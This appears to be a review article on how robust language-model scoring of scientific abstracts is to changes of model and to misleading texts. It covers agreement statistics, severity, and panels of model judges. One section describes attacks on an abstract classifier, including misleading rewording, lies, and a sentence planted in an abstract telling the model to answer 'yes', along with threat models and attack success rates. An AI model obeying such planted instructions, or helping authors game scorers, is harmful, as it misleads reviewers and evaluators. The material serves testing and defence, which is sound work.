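# Robustness of language-model scoring to the choice of model and to misleading texts, and how to test it

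## Scoring text with language models, and what robustness means

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Because it can follow instructions in ordinary language, people use it as a rater. They describe what they want to know, supply a document, and ask for a grade or a category. Scientific abstracts, the short summaries at the start of papers, suit this method well because databases hold them in bulk. *AISysRev* (Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that typically processes 100 to 300 abstracts a minute.

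A result from such a rater is robust if it survives changes that should not matter. Two such changes come up in practice: the model changes because its maker withdraws it or a cheaper one appears, or the text changes because an author who expects a model to read it writes it to mislead.

### The parts of a scorer

A scorer is a language model together with its prompt (the instructions that accompany every text) and its settings. *TiAb Review Plugin* (Kataoka, Banno and colleagues, 2026) describes a scorer built for systematic reviews, which try to gather all the research on a question and so begin with thousands of search results. Reviewers write criteria for which papers to include. In one test, the criteria included animal studies of depression and excluded human studies and papers on "depression" of the breathing or the heart. The software sends the model the criteria with one title and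 abstract at a time. The model returns a probability between 0 and 1 that the paper belongs in the review, along with reasons and supporting passages.

A threshold turns that number into a decision. The test set held 1,993 records, 280 of them relevant. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and a threshold of 0.5, the scorer found 88.9% of the relevant papers (its recall), or about 249. Of the papers it let through, 72.2% were relevant (its precision), so a human would have had about 345 to read. Lowering the threshold to 0.05, which doesn't affect how the model reads the abstracts, raised recall to 97.5% and cut precision to 38.9%, so a human would have had some 700 papers to read, about 273 of them relevant.

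The output can take other forms. AISysRev prompts the model for a yes or no, a rating from 1 to 7 and a probability for each abstract. *Prestige over merit* (2025) used two prompts that cast the model as a journal editor, one asking for a quality score from 1 to 100 and the other for a binary decision (1 or 0) to reject or proceed. A scorer can also choose between two texts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the model gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs when it scored them separately, but a direct comparison almost always produced a winner. However, the order of the candidates can affect the verdict. When Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models in their test, changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

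A test of language-model scoring therefore applies to more than the model. *Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, ties any validation to the whole instrument: model version, prompt, rubric, scale, decoding settings (which govern how the model picks its words) and threshold. The prompt alone can make a considerable difference. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports tests of 515 prompts, in which including the review's selection criteria raised F1, a measure that combines recall and precision, by about 8 percentage points.

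When several models vote, the voting rule also belongs on the list. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) screened 445 papers for studies conducted in the software industry. A human chose 33 papers, and three models chose 43 when all three had to agree. Two of those models would have chosen 228 if a vote from either had been enough.

### What people use scorers for

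Language models score abstracts for four main purposes, including screening for systematic reviews, as in the extension above, and research assessment. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) concerns articles from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. Three ChatGPT models graded each article from its title and abstract alone, on the REF scale from one star (nationally recognised) to four (world-leading). The study averaged repeated runs, then converted the averages to percentile ranks.

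Editorial triage is the decision whether to send a submitted manuscript to reviewers. Human editors often make it from little more than the title, abstract and cover letter, according to *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), and the survey *AI4Research* (2025) lists preliminary scoring among the tools that publishers have introduced at this stage. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) proposes that a model score each manuscript as ready or not ready, and that those scored not ready go back to their authors before the journal approaches any reviewers. That system would read whole manuscripts, so it is only loosely related to the abstract classifier.

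The remaining use is sorting by topic or by risk. *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling* (Pugh, Crossley and Hamis, 2026) used a small open model, Qwen3:8b, to sort 22,936 articles into biology and not-biology, and then to sort the biology articles into ecology, epidemiology, oncology and other. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* used AI-assisted screening to narrow down roughly 34,000 search results, starting with titles and abstracts. A risk screen works the same way with different criteria. It might flag abstracts that describe how to make a pathogen more transmissible.

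### Four properties that come apart

A classifier might decide whether an abstract reports a randomised trial of a sleep drug. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the drug and which get a placebo or another treatment. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so the drug is a good explanation for a clear difference in how they sleep afterwards. Suppose a tester has 100 abstracts and knows that 20 report such trials.

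Four things could be good or bad about this classifier:

- accuracy: how often its answers match the truth, or the best reference the tester has;
- repeatability: whether it gives the same answer when it reads the same abstract again;
- robustness to the choice of model: whether the answers stay the same when another model takes over with the same prompt;
- robustness to misleading texts: whether the answers stay right when authors try to make them wrong.

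A classifier that always answers "no" gets 80 of the 100 abstracts right. It is perfectly repeatable, and no wording in an abstract can change its answer, but it misses every trial. A classifier that gets 95 right, mostly by looking for the word "randomised", is accurate and repeatable, but anyone can fool it by working that word into an abstract. Accuracy also doesn't determine how often models agree. Two models that each get 90 right agree on all 100 abstracts if they misclassify the same ten, so full agreement can hide shared mistakes. If their mistakes don't overlap, they agree on only 80.

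Real systems also give consistent answers that differ from human judgments. In *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling*, Smetana and Khazanovich (2026) had GPT-4o-mini assign 1,519 engineering abstracts to topics five times. At least three of the five runs agreed for 96.2% of the abstracts. The researchers also classified a random sample themselves, without seeing the model's labels, and found the model was 75.9% accurate. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening*, Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on the decisions from one review. It then gave identical answers on every run and agreed with the human coder on 86.4% of papers, so its disagreements on the other 13.6% were also the same every time.

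Wrongly including a text and wrongly excluding one are both errors, but they seldom do equal harm. Pugh and colleagues checked 150 abstracts that the model had initially labelled "biology" and 150 it had labelled "not-biology". The "biology" labels were right 95% of the time and the "not-biology" labels 89%, which implies that about 1,700 biology papers were discarded. The team accepted this loss because a non-biology paper would contaminate their comparison of subfields, while a missing biology paper would mostly shrink the sample. Reviewers looking for every trial of a drug would rather include some irrelevant papers than miss relevant ones.

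A scorer's repeatability determines its noise floor, which is how often, or how far, a score changes when the same scorer reads the same text again. Many models pick their words partly at random, so the floor is often above zero. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) drew ten ratings of each response from 12 models and found enough variation to call single ratings unreliable. To show that a new model or a new wording affected scores, the change must be larger than this floor. If 3 labels in 100 change on a rerun and 4 change after a switch of model, there is almost no evidence that the switch had an effect.

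Switching models usually does more than that. Kataoka and colleagues ran ten models on the depression records with the same prompt and a threshold of 0.5, each in the setting that gave it the highest recall. Recall ranged from 85.0% (238 of the 280 relevant papers) to 96.1% (269), and the newest models were often among the stricter ones despite an instruction to include papers when in doubt. Such differences are partly due to severity, meaning how strict a model is on average. Severity is easier to correct, either by moving the threshold or, in research assessment, by comparing ranks. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) compares ranks because ChatGPT's scores and the REF's have different distributions. A change in which papers score highest is harder to correct, and detecting it requires the agreement statistics in the next section.

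### Why abstracts are a special case

An abstract runs to a few hundred words at most, so one phrase can determine how it is judged. Its author has a reason to choose flattering words, since the abstract also helps get the paper read. Most of what a sceptical reader would need to check the claims is elsewhere, including the protocol, the data and how patients ended up in each group.

Even honest abstracts can cause screening errors, because some criteria cannot be judged from a title and abstract (Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä, *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, 2026). In an example from Mäntylä and colleagues, the model rejected a paper on estimating the effort of software projects because its abstract did not mention expert judgment, while the human screeners kept it in case the full text did. One remedy is to add a third label. In *Artificial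 Intelligence for Evidence Synthesis of Emerging Biologics to Improve Skeletal Health*, GPT-4o could answer "maybe" when an abstract gave too little reason to exclude a study. It caught all 13 studies that the humans finally selected, but also included 96 studies needlessly in the first round.

Models also give too much weight to what an abstract does mention. In the study by Mäntylä and colleagues, one model included a paper on managing diabetes in a review of women in open-source software because the insulin-delivery software was open source. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated nearly any claim of relevance to industry as a sign that the study had taken place in industry. Nobody wrote these abstracts to mislead a model, but an author who wanted to could learn from them which words to add.

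Giving the model more text may not improve its quality scores. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's scores correlate with expert scores about equally well whether the model gets the full article or only the title and abstract, and concludes that the scores are guesses from patterns and not real evaluations. If that is right, the scores depend largely on whether a paper sounds like a good one, and authors control how a paper sounds more fully than anything else about it.

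### Misleading the sleep-drug classifier

Suppose a clinic draws 40 of its insomnia patients at random, gives them all a drug for six weeks, and finds that they fall asleep 20 minutes sooner. This uncontrolled before-and-after study cannot show that the drug works, because people tend to seek help when their sleep is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. A plain abstract would say that every patient took the drug and that there was no comparison group. A misleading one might read: "In this prospective clinical trial, 40 randomly selected adults with insomnia received active treatment. Sleep onset improved by 20 minutes versus control values." Each phrase can be defended, because the patients were randomly selected, though not randomly assigned to treatment, and the "control values" are their own measurements from before they took the drug. This is a merit-preserving rewording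 because the study itself is unchanged.

The author could also lie and write that half the patients were randomly assigned to a placebo. No person or model could catch the lie from the abstract alone, so the tester has to take the correct label from the full paper or a trial register. If the label came from the abstract, an answer based on the lie would be marked correct.

A cruder method is to put a sentence in the abstract that tells the model to answer "yes". This is possible because the model receives both the criteria and the abstract as plain text. Models can confuse instructions with the material to be graded even without an attack. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) reports that when prompts included four graded articles as examples before the one to be graded, Llama 4 and Mistral graded all five in a few cases.

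Authors may use a misleading text for inflation or evasion. Inflation means gaining a good score or a welcome label, as when the before-and-after study passes for a trial or a two-star paper passes for a four-star one. Evasion means escaping a flag or an exclusion, as when a researcher describes a risky pathogen experiment in bland terms. Inflation mostly works by adding features the scorer responds to, and evasion by leaving them out. A single abstract can do both, as the sleep abstract does when it adds the vocabulary of trials and drops the admission that there was no comparison group. The distinction matters when someone sets the threshold, because flagging everything doubtful makes a risk screen hard to evade, while admitting everything doubtful leaves a review screen vulnerable to inflation.

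How worrying this is depends on the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. In the sleep drug example, the author might want the label "randomised trial", know that a language model does the screening but not which one, be able to reword the abstract but not alter the study, and have 20 drafts to try on a public chatbot. An attacker who knew the exact prompt and could query the real classifier without limit would be far more dangerous, and testing against the weaker attacker gives little evidence of how the classifier would perform against this one.

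The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of texts whose label or score changes as the attacker intended. It can't be interpreted without a stated criterion for success. Suppose the classifier correctly rejects 46 of 50 honest abstracts of before-and-after studies, and 15 of those 46 pass as trials after rewording. The success rate is then 33%. Including the four abstracts that passed both before and after rewording would raise it to 19 out of 50, or 38%. If 2 of the 46 pass when the classifier is rerun on the honest versions, the noise floor is 4%, and the 33% should be compared with that. For numerical scores, the criterion must also specify what change counts. A rise from 0.30 to 0.45 is a success if any rise counts, but a failure if the score has to cross a threshold of 0.5.

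## How far models agree when they score the same texts

When two models score the same abstracts, the measured agreement between their labels or numbers depends on the statistic, because each common statistic leaves something out. For example, two models can rank 100 abstracts in exactly the same order and still give different labels to 20 of them.

### Four measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of texts that both scorers label the same way. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 abstracts, and model B passes 40 of those 60 and none of the rest. They agree on the 40 that both pass and the 40 that both fail, so agreement is 80%. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If each model passed abstracts at random, at the same rate as before, both would pass an abstract 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and both would fail it 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 48%.

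Cohen's kappa, usually just called kappa, takes out the luck. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could be:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial.

In this example, 0.62 is also the highest kappa that pass rates of 60% and 40% allow. Model B passes nothing that A fails, so the two may rank the abstracts identically, with B applying a higher threshold. If they do, raising A's threshold until it passes only 40 abstracts makes every label match. If instead each model passes 50 abstracts and only 40 are the same, the models disagree about which abstracts are better, and changing a threshold can't fix that. Agreement is again 80% and kappa is 0.60, so kappa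 alone hardly distinguishes this case from the first.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked people to mark whether messages by AI assistants leaked private information and whether they omitted something the task needed. The annotators agreed on 78.4% of the leak labels and 75.8% of the omission labels, but kappa was 0.56 for leaks and 0.12 for omissions. They marked omissions in only 16.5% of messages, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

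Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings on a scale are close, whereas ordinary kappa counts any difference as a full disagreement. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a model's ratings on a five-level scale matched the combined ratings of five experts exactly in 66.7% of cases and were within one level in 98.5%. Weighted kappa was 0.84.

Rank correlation compares the order in which two models place the texts. Spearman's correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the share of text pairs that the models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both run from −1 to 1, and neither measures differences in severity. If one model's scores are always 20 points below another's, their rank correlation is 1, although the models may make very different decisions at a fixed threshold.

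Kendall's W extends the comparison to several scorers. It adds up the ranks that each text receives and asks how widely the totals vary. With m scorers and n texts,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each text's rank total and the average total. If every scorer produces the same order, W is 1. Random rankings give an average of 1/m rather than 0, so a W of 0.25 from four models means no agreement at all. Like the other rank measures, W ignores severity, and it doesn't identify a scorer that is out of line with the rest.

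### Severity and ranking in practice

Real data closely match the example of models A and B. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems answer questions about office documents. Experts broke each reference answer into short claims, and three models separately judged whether a system's answer contained each claim. Claude Opus 4.6 judged 63.5% of the claims to be present, GPT-5.4 Thinking 53.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 41.7%.

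| Pair of judges | Claims on which they disagree | Gap between pass rates | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 11.1% | 9.9 points | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini | 14.0% | 11.9 points | 0.72 |
| Claude and Gemini | 22.0% | 21.8 points | 0.58 |

The gap between pass rates accounts for most of the disagreement in every pair. For Claude and Gemini, the gap and the disagreement rate together imply that Claude alone passed about 21.9% of all claims and Gemini alone passed about 0.1%, so almost all of their disagreement comes from Gemini being more severe. Because these judges gave yes-or-no verdicts, testers can't correct for severity by moving a threshold. To do that, they have to ask for a probability or a graded score from the start.

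Models can also be stricter than people. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a model graded answers to legal questions against official answers and agreed with human graders 88.3% of the time. In 10.8% of cases it failed an answer that the humans passed, and in 0.9% it passed one that they failed. Some of the answers it rejected were correct but lacked detail.

*Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) found average scores for journal articles of 3.22 stars from ChatGPT 4o, 3.15 from ChatGPT 4o-mini and 2.66 from Google's Gemma 3 27B. Their correlations with expert scores were much closer together, at 0.285, 0.252 and 0.239. The expert score was the average for the author's department, a rough proxy for the quality of one article. Similar correlations with experts don't prove that the models rank the articles alike, because two models could each correlate at 0.25 with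 the experts and not at all with each other.

The strongest agreement comes from *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), which compared rankings of whole systems. In it, 23 AI systems answered 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. Four models graded the answers with the official marking schemes, and W across their rankings was 0.984. Tau for pairs of graders ranged from 0.897 to 0.945, which means that any two graders disagreed on the order of only about 7 to 13 of the 253 pairs of systems. Some graders still gave higher scores than others. For example, Gemini 3 Pro gave the top system 7.43 out of 10, and GPT-5.1 gave it 6.45.

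This result is compatible with the wide gaps among the office-document judges. W ignores differences in severity, which were the main source of those judges' disagreement. Each system's score was also an average over 74 questions, so disagreements about single answers partly cancelled out. The systems' averages were spread widely, from 1.82 to 6.97, so most of the systems were easy to rank. A classifier of abstracts has none of these advantages when it judges a single abstract near its threshold.

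Agreement also rises when a question leaves little to judgement. Pires and colleagues had one model write answers with access to the marking scheme, and the four graders gave those answers an average of 9.957. An answer with one serious gap is harder to score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached an acceptable conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, and three models gave it 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The examiner who gave it 1 and the models all commented on the missing section, so they differed only over how many marks to deduct for it. "Does this abstract report a randomised trial?" is nearer to a question with a checkable answer than "How good is this research?", which leaves much more to judgement.

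### Agreement on scientific papers

Studies of papers show the same contrast between describing research and judging it. In *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate about 45,000 abstracts from most basic to most applied, then trained a statistical model on those ratings to score 62 million publications. Across ten setups with different models, prompts and definitions, Spearman correlations were 0.92 to 0.98. Agreement is easier on this task because the sample spans all of science, from pure theory to medical devices, and an abstract's vocabulary is a strong clue to where it belongs. The statistical model may also raise agreement by smoothing out oddities in individual ratings.

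The largest comparison of quality scores is in Thelwall (2026), *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* He scored 73,489 articles from 15 health and life-science journals on the REF's four-star scale, five times each with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and five times each with Gemma 3 27B. From titles and abstracts alone, GPT-OSS gave an average score of 2.456 and Gemma gave 2.690. When he averaged the scores by journal, the correlations between models and between inputs (abstracts or full texts) were all at least 0.93.

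Those journal averages hide differences in how the models score particular topics. To find them, Thelwall subtracted one model's score from the other's for each article, split the articles at the median difference, and looked for words that were more common on one side. A constant gap in severity doesn't affect the split, because it shifts every difference by the same amount. Gemma gave relatively higher scores to machine-learning research. An article's correct score can't depend on which model reads it, so at least one of the two models is biased by topic, though the comparison can't show which.

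Some of the differences could come from how widely each model spreads its scores. GPT-OSS's journal averages for abstracts span 0.48 stars, compared with 0.38 for Gemma's, and a model with a narrower spread gives relatively higher scores to whatever the other model marks down. Thelwall also compared the wording of abstracts that GPT-OSS scored above and below the median. "We" appeared in 55.5% of the higher-scoring abstracts and 39.1% of the lower-scoring ones, while "questionnaire" was about three times as common in the lower-scoring group. He leaves open whether such patterns reflect bias or real differences in quality.

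Screening papers for a review involves narrower questions, but disagreements remain. Mäntylä and colleagues compared models with human screeners in six software-engineering reviews and found kappas from 0.52 to 0.77. Their table lists 108 disagreements by cause. In about a third, the model drew a wrong conclusion about a paper's topic. About a fifth concerned papers that only touched on the review's subject. About a sixth were about what a term covers, as when a model excluded a study at Volvo Trucks because it didn't count a truck maker as part of the software industry. Five were human errors.

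Kappa can be a misleading measure of such a screen. For the review of studies conducted in industry, it was 0.77 when three models all had to vote for a paper, and would have been 0.133 if a vote from either of two models had been enough. The published counts imply that the strict rule found 30 of the 33 papers the human chose, and that the loose rule would have found 32. Kappa is lower under the loose rule because it would have let in 196 papers that the human rejected, compared with 13 under the strict rule. The loose rule is still slightly better for reviewers who mainly want to avoid missing a study.

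Average error can also mislead. Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, had five open models score 26,391 manuscripts out of 10 from the title, keywords and abstract. The models' scores differed from those of human reviewers by 2.7 to 3.5 points on average, and their Spearman correlations with the reviewers' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.153. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-smallest error even though it had the lowest correlation. Its scores were less inflated than most, but they carried almost no information about which manuscripts the reviewers preferred. The models were at a disadvantage because the reviewers had read the full papers, although giving models the full text didn't bring a proportionate improvement.

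### Agreement among models and agreement with experts

Several studies find that models' scores agree more with each other than with experts' scores. *Large Language Models as Evaluators for Scientific Synthesis* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.786 between GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral and of 0.710 between human annotators, but only weak correlations between models and humans. These correlations were calculated from averages by subject area, so they rest on few data points. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026), which covers 58 information-science articles, scores from different versions of ChatGPT tended to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores from the department's own experts. Gemini's correlations were mostly low, except when it was given only titles and abstracts.

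Models that agree closely with each other can still differ by company in how well they agree with experts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models and experts on 24 papers about microbes and cancer. The models agreed with each other significantly more than the experts did. Adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano to the group of experts left the group's agreement unchanged, but adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it.

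Models may agree more with each other than with human experts because they learn from similar material and so make similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) estimates that ten model judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Noise in the human scores could also explain the difference. If two experts' scores correlate at only 0.4 and their errors are independent, even perfectly accurate model scores would correlate with either expert's at no more than about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4). Model scores averaged over 30 runs, as in the study of 58 articles, have little random noise to lower their correlations. A higher correlation among models than between models and experts is therefore weak evidence of a shared bias.

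Model–expert agreement is more informative when compared with agreement between experts. In the study of scientific laws, kappa between the model and the combined expert labels was 0.77 for one of the three ratings, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. The other two ratings showed the same pattern. This supports using the model as a substitute for one more expert. By contrast, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) found low reliability on every dimension across four raters, two biotechnology students and two models, who applied one rubric to 100 AI-written assessments of biomedical claims. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones may be better.

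Model scores can also correlate strongly with expert scores for things larger than a single paper. In one subject area of the REF, *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* found correlations of 0.67 to 0.82 between three models' scores and expert scores for departments' research environments.

### Separating model, prompt and repeat run

When a score changes, the model, the prompt or plain randomness may be responsible. A tester can separate them by running every abstract through each combination of model and prompt several times. In a simple form,

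score = abstract's average + model severity + prompt severity + re-ranking by model + re-ranking by prompt + run noise.

The difference between two models' overall averages estimates the difference in their severity. Suppose one model gives two abstracts 0.8 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The second model is stricter by 0.2 on both. If it gives them 0.45 and 0.55 instead, its average is still 0.2 lower, but it has also reversed their order. Subtracting 0.2 from the first model's scores won't reproduce this re-ranking. The spread between identical runs estimates the noise. Averaging five runs cuts the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of about 2.2 (the square root of 5) but doesn't change the other terms.

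In the office-document benchmark, scores varied much less between repeated runs than between judges. When Shaik and colleagues had the three-model panel grade the same answers three times, a system's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points, while the judges' pass rates differed by as much as 21.8 points. Each overall score averages thousands of majority verdicts, so single verdicts could change more often between runs than the small standard deviation suggests. The gain from adding selection criteria showed that prompts also matter.

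### How a change of model can change a finding

Researchers often use labels from a model to compare groups of texts. If the model makes errors at different rates in the two groups, the errors can create a false difference or hide a real one. Suppose 30% of the abstracts in each of two fields report randomised trials. A model that misses a tenth of the trials in both fields finds 27% in each, which correctly shows no difference between the fields. Another model misses a tenth in one field and a third in the other, and finds 27% and 20%. With 1,000 abstracts per field, that false difference would be statistically significant.

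Thelwall's journal averages contain a small reversal of this kind. From abstracts, GPT-OSS scored *Agronomy* 0.021 stars above *Nutrients*, while Gemma scored *Nutrients* 0.039 stars above *Agronomy*. These gaps matter little, but with 5,000 articles from each journal, a significance test can detect small differences, so two researchers using different models could report opposite results.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured how often the choice of model and prompt can lead to a wrong statistical conclusion. Its labelling tasks include politeness, hate speech, political ideology and attitudes to climate change. At least one combination of model and prompt led to a wrong conclusion in 96.3% of cases, and at least one led to the right conclusion in 98.9%, so both outcomes were possible in at least 95% of cases. When the choice was restricted to the top models, the share of cases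 where a wrong conclusion was possible fell to 66.5%. In 58.4% of cases, at least two top models could lead to the wrong conclusion.

These figures describe what a researcher could obtain by trying combinations until one gave the desired answer. They don't measure how often a researcher who fixes the model and prompt in advance would get a wrong answer, which should happen less often. But a researcher who tries several models and reports only the one with the clearest result may get a wrong answer without intending to deceive.

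### What brings models closer together

Separate thresholds or ranks can correct for differences in severity. When models rank the texts differently, the task information given to the models needs to change, and the criteria are the obvious place to start. The Volvo Trucks disagreement would probably disappear if the criteria explicitly included any company that develops software. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend checking how a model interprets key terms before screening starts, though they note that future studies still need to test their recommendations. Shaik and colleagues rewrote vague claims for similar reasons. They changed "States downloads should be blocked" to a claim about sensitive documents on devices that don't comply with security rules. Most sets of claims needed two or three rounds of revision.

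Clearer criteria can also increase agreement without making the scores more accurate, as would happen if every model were instructed to pass any abstract containing the word "randomised".

Human-labelled examples increased agreement between models in a direct test. Tamber and colleagues asked four models from OpenAI and Google to judge messages for leaks and omissions, with and without people's labels and explanations for two other messages written for the same task. With these examples, average kappa between models rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions, and all six pairs of models agreed more on both.

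The gain in accuracy was smaller. The researchers carefully labelled 60 messages themselves. Showing the models human labels for one other message raised their average kappa with the researchers' labels from 0.45 to 0.54 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.37 for omissions, though two of the four models got slightly worse on omissions. The gains in agreement and accuracy aren't strictly comparable, because the two tests used different messages and different amounts of human material, but models that all read the same annotations can also pick up the annotators' mistakes. Abstract screening is harder in one further way, because these examples concerned the same task that the models were judging, whereas a reviewer would have to choose a few labelled abstracts to guide decisions about thousands of others.

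## What a panel of models adds on ordinary texts

When models disagree about a text, an obvious remedy is to have several of them score it and combine the results. Such a panel can take a majority vote on labels, or the mean, median or minimum of numerical scores. A panel costs more to run than a single model, so its users hope it will do better than its best member alone. That depends largely on whether the members make the same mistakes.

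### The jury theorem

The case for panels goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges vote on a question with two possible answers, and each has the same probability of being right, above one half. If the judges err independently, so that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, the majority is right more often than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

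If each judge is right 68% of the time, a majority of three is right 76% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.68³ = 0.314) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.68² × 0.32 = 0.444). For nine judges, the probability of five or more correct votes is about 87%.

Shared mistakes can cancel this gain. Suppose model A classifies nine of ten abstracts correctly, while B and C misclassify the same three and no others. If A is right about those three, B and C outvote it each time, and the majority gets seven right, two fewer than A alone.

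### Effective votes

A formula from survey sampling measures how much a panel loses in this way. Record each judge's result on a text as 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Suppose these results have the same variance v for every judge, and let r be the average correlation between the mistakes of two judges. The sum of k results contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, which average rv. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the panel's average:

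variance = (v / k) × (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v / n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally steady:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

k judges count as k votes if the correlation r between them is 0, and as one vote if r is 1. Nine judges with r = 0.391 provide 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges raises this number toward a limit of 1 / r, which is about 2.6 at this correlation.

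The number of effective votes doesn't by itself determine a panel's accuracy, which also depends on how accurate the individual judges are and how their mistakes cluster. Two panels with the same r can therefore have majority votes that differ in accuracy.

### Nine models, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged items from three datasets of natural language inference, a standard test of reading. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In the third dataset, AlphaNLI, a model reads two observations and picks the more likely of two explanations for what happened in between. Every item has labels from 100 people, and their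 most common answer counts as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, split equally among items with low, medium and high human disagreement.

On MNLI, the majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best member, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8% of the time. The panel did worse than its best member on SNLI (77.7% against 84.2%) and on AlphaNLI (88.7% against 91.2%). The nine models provided between 2.18 and 2.48 effective votes.

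The models often made mistakes on the same items. On MNLI, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51, so 9.1% of the panel's 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

Some of this bunching could occur without any shared bias, because many judges may get the same hard item wrong. Kohli tested this by sorting the items into three groups by human disagreement, measuring each model's pattern of errors in each group, and simulating judges that voted independently with those patterns. The simulated panel was right 94.0% of the time on MNLI, 91.7% on SNLI and 96.3% on AlphaNLI, which is 8 to 22 points above the real panel. (The MNLI figure can exceed the 87% calculated earlier because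 there are three labels, so wrong votes can split between two of them and the correct label can win with four votes out of nine.) Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten groups instead of three. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of difficulty for models, so part of the remaining gap may reflect items that are easy for people but hard for models.

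Changes to the set-up made little difference. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the number of effective votes on MNLI between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the panel again provided about two effective votes and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member.

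Using models from different companies helped only a little. Mistakes correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. By contrast, Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same items.

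### Best member or average member

A panel's best member is harder to beat than its average member. Kohli's error rates for MNLI imply that the average member was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat it by 4.5 points but barely matched Qwen3-32B, the best member. This difference helps explain why earlier work was more favourable to panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller, varied models outperformed single large judges across six datasets. Kohli reads that result as a win over the average judge, which a panel achieves by averaging out individual models' quirks.

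The fair baseline depends on what the user knows. Nobody can identify the best member of a panel without some labelled texts, and the best member changes with the task. On SNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Qwen3-32B at the top. A user who has no labelled texts can run a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a poor model. A few hundred labelled abstracts would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the 6.5 points on SNLI, and the user would then do better to run the best model alone.

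### Cleverer ways of counting

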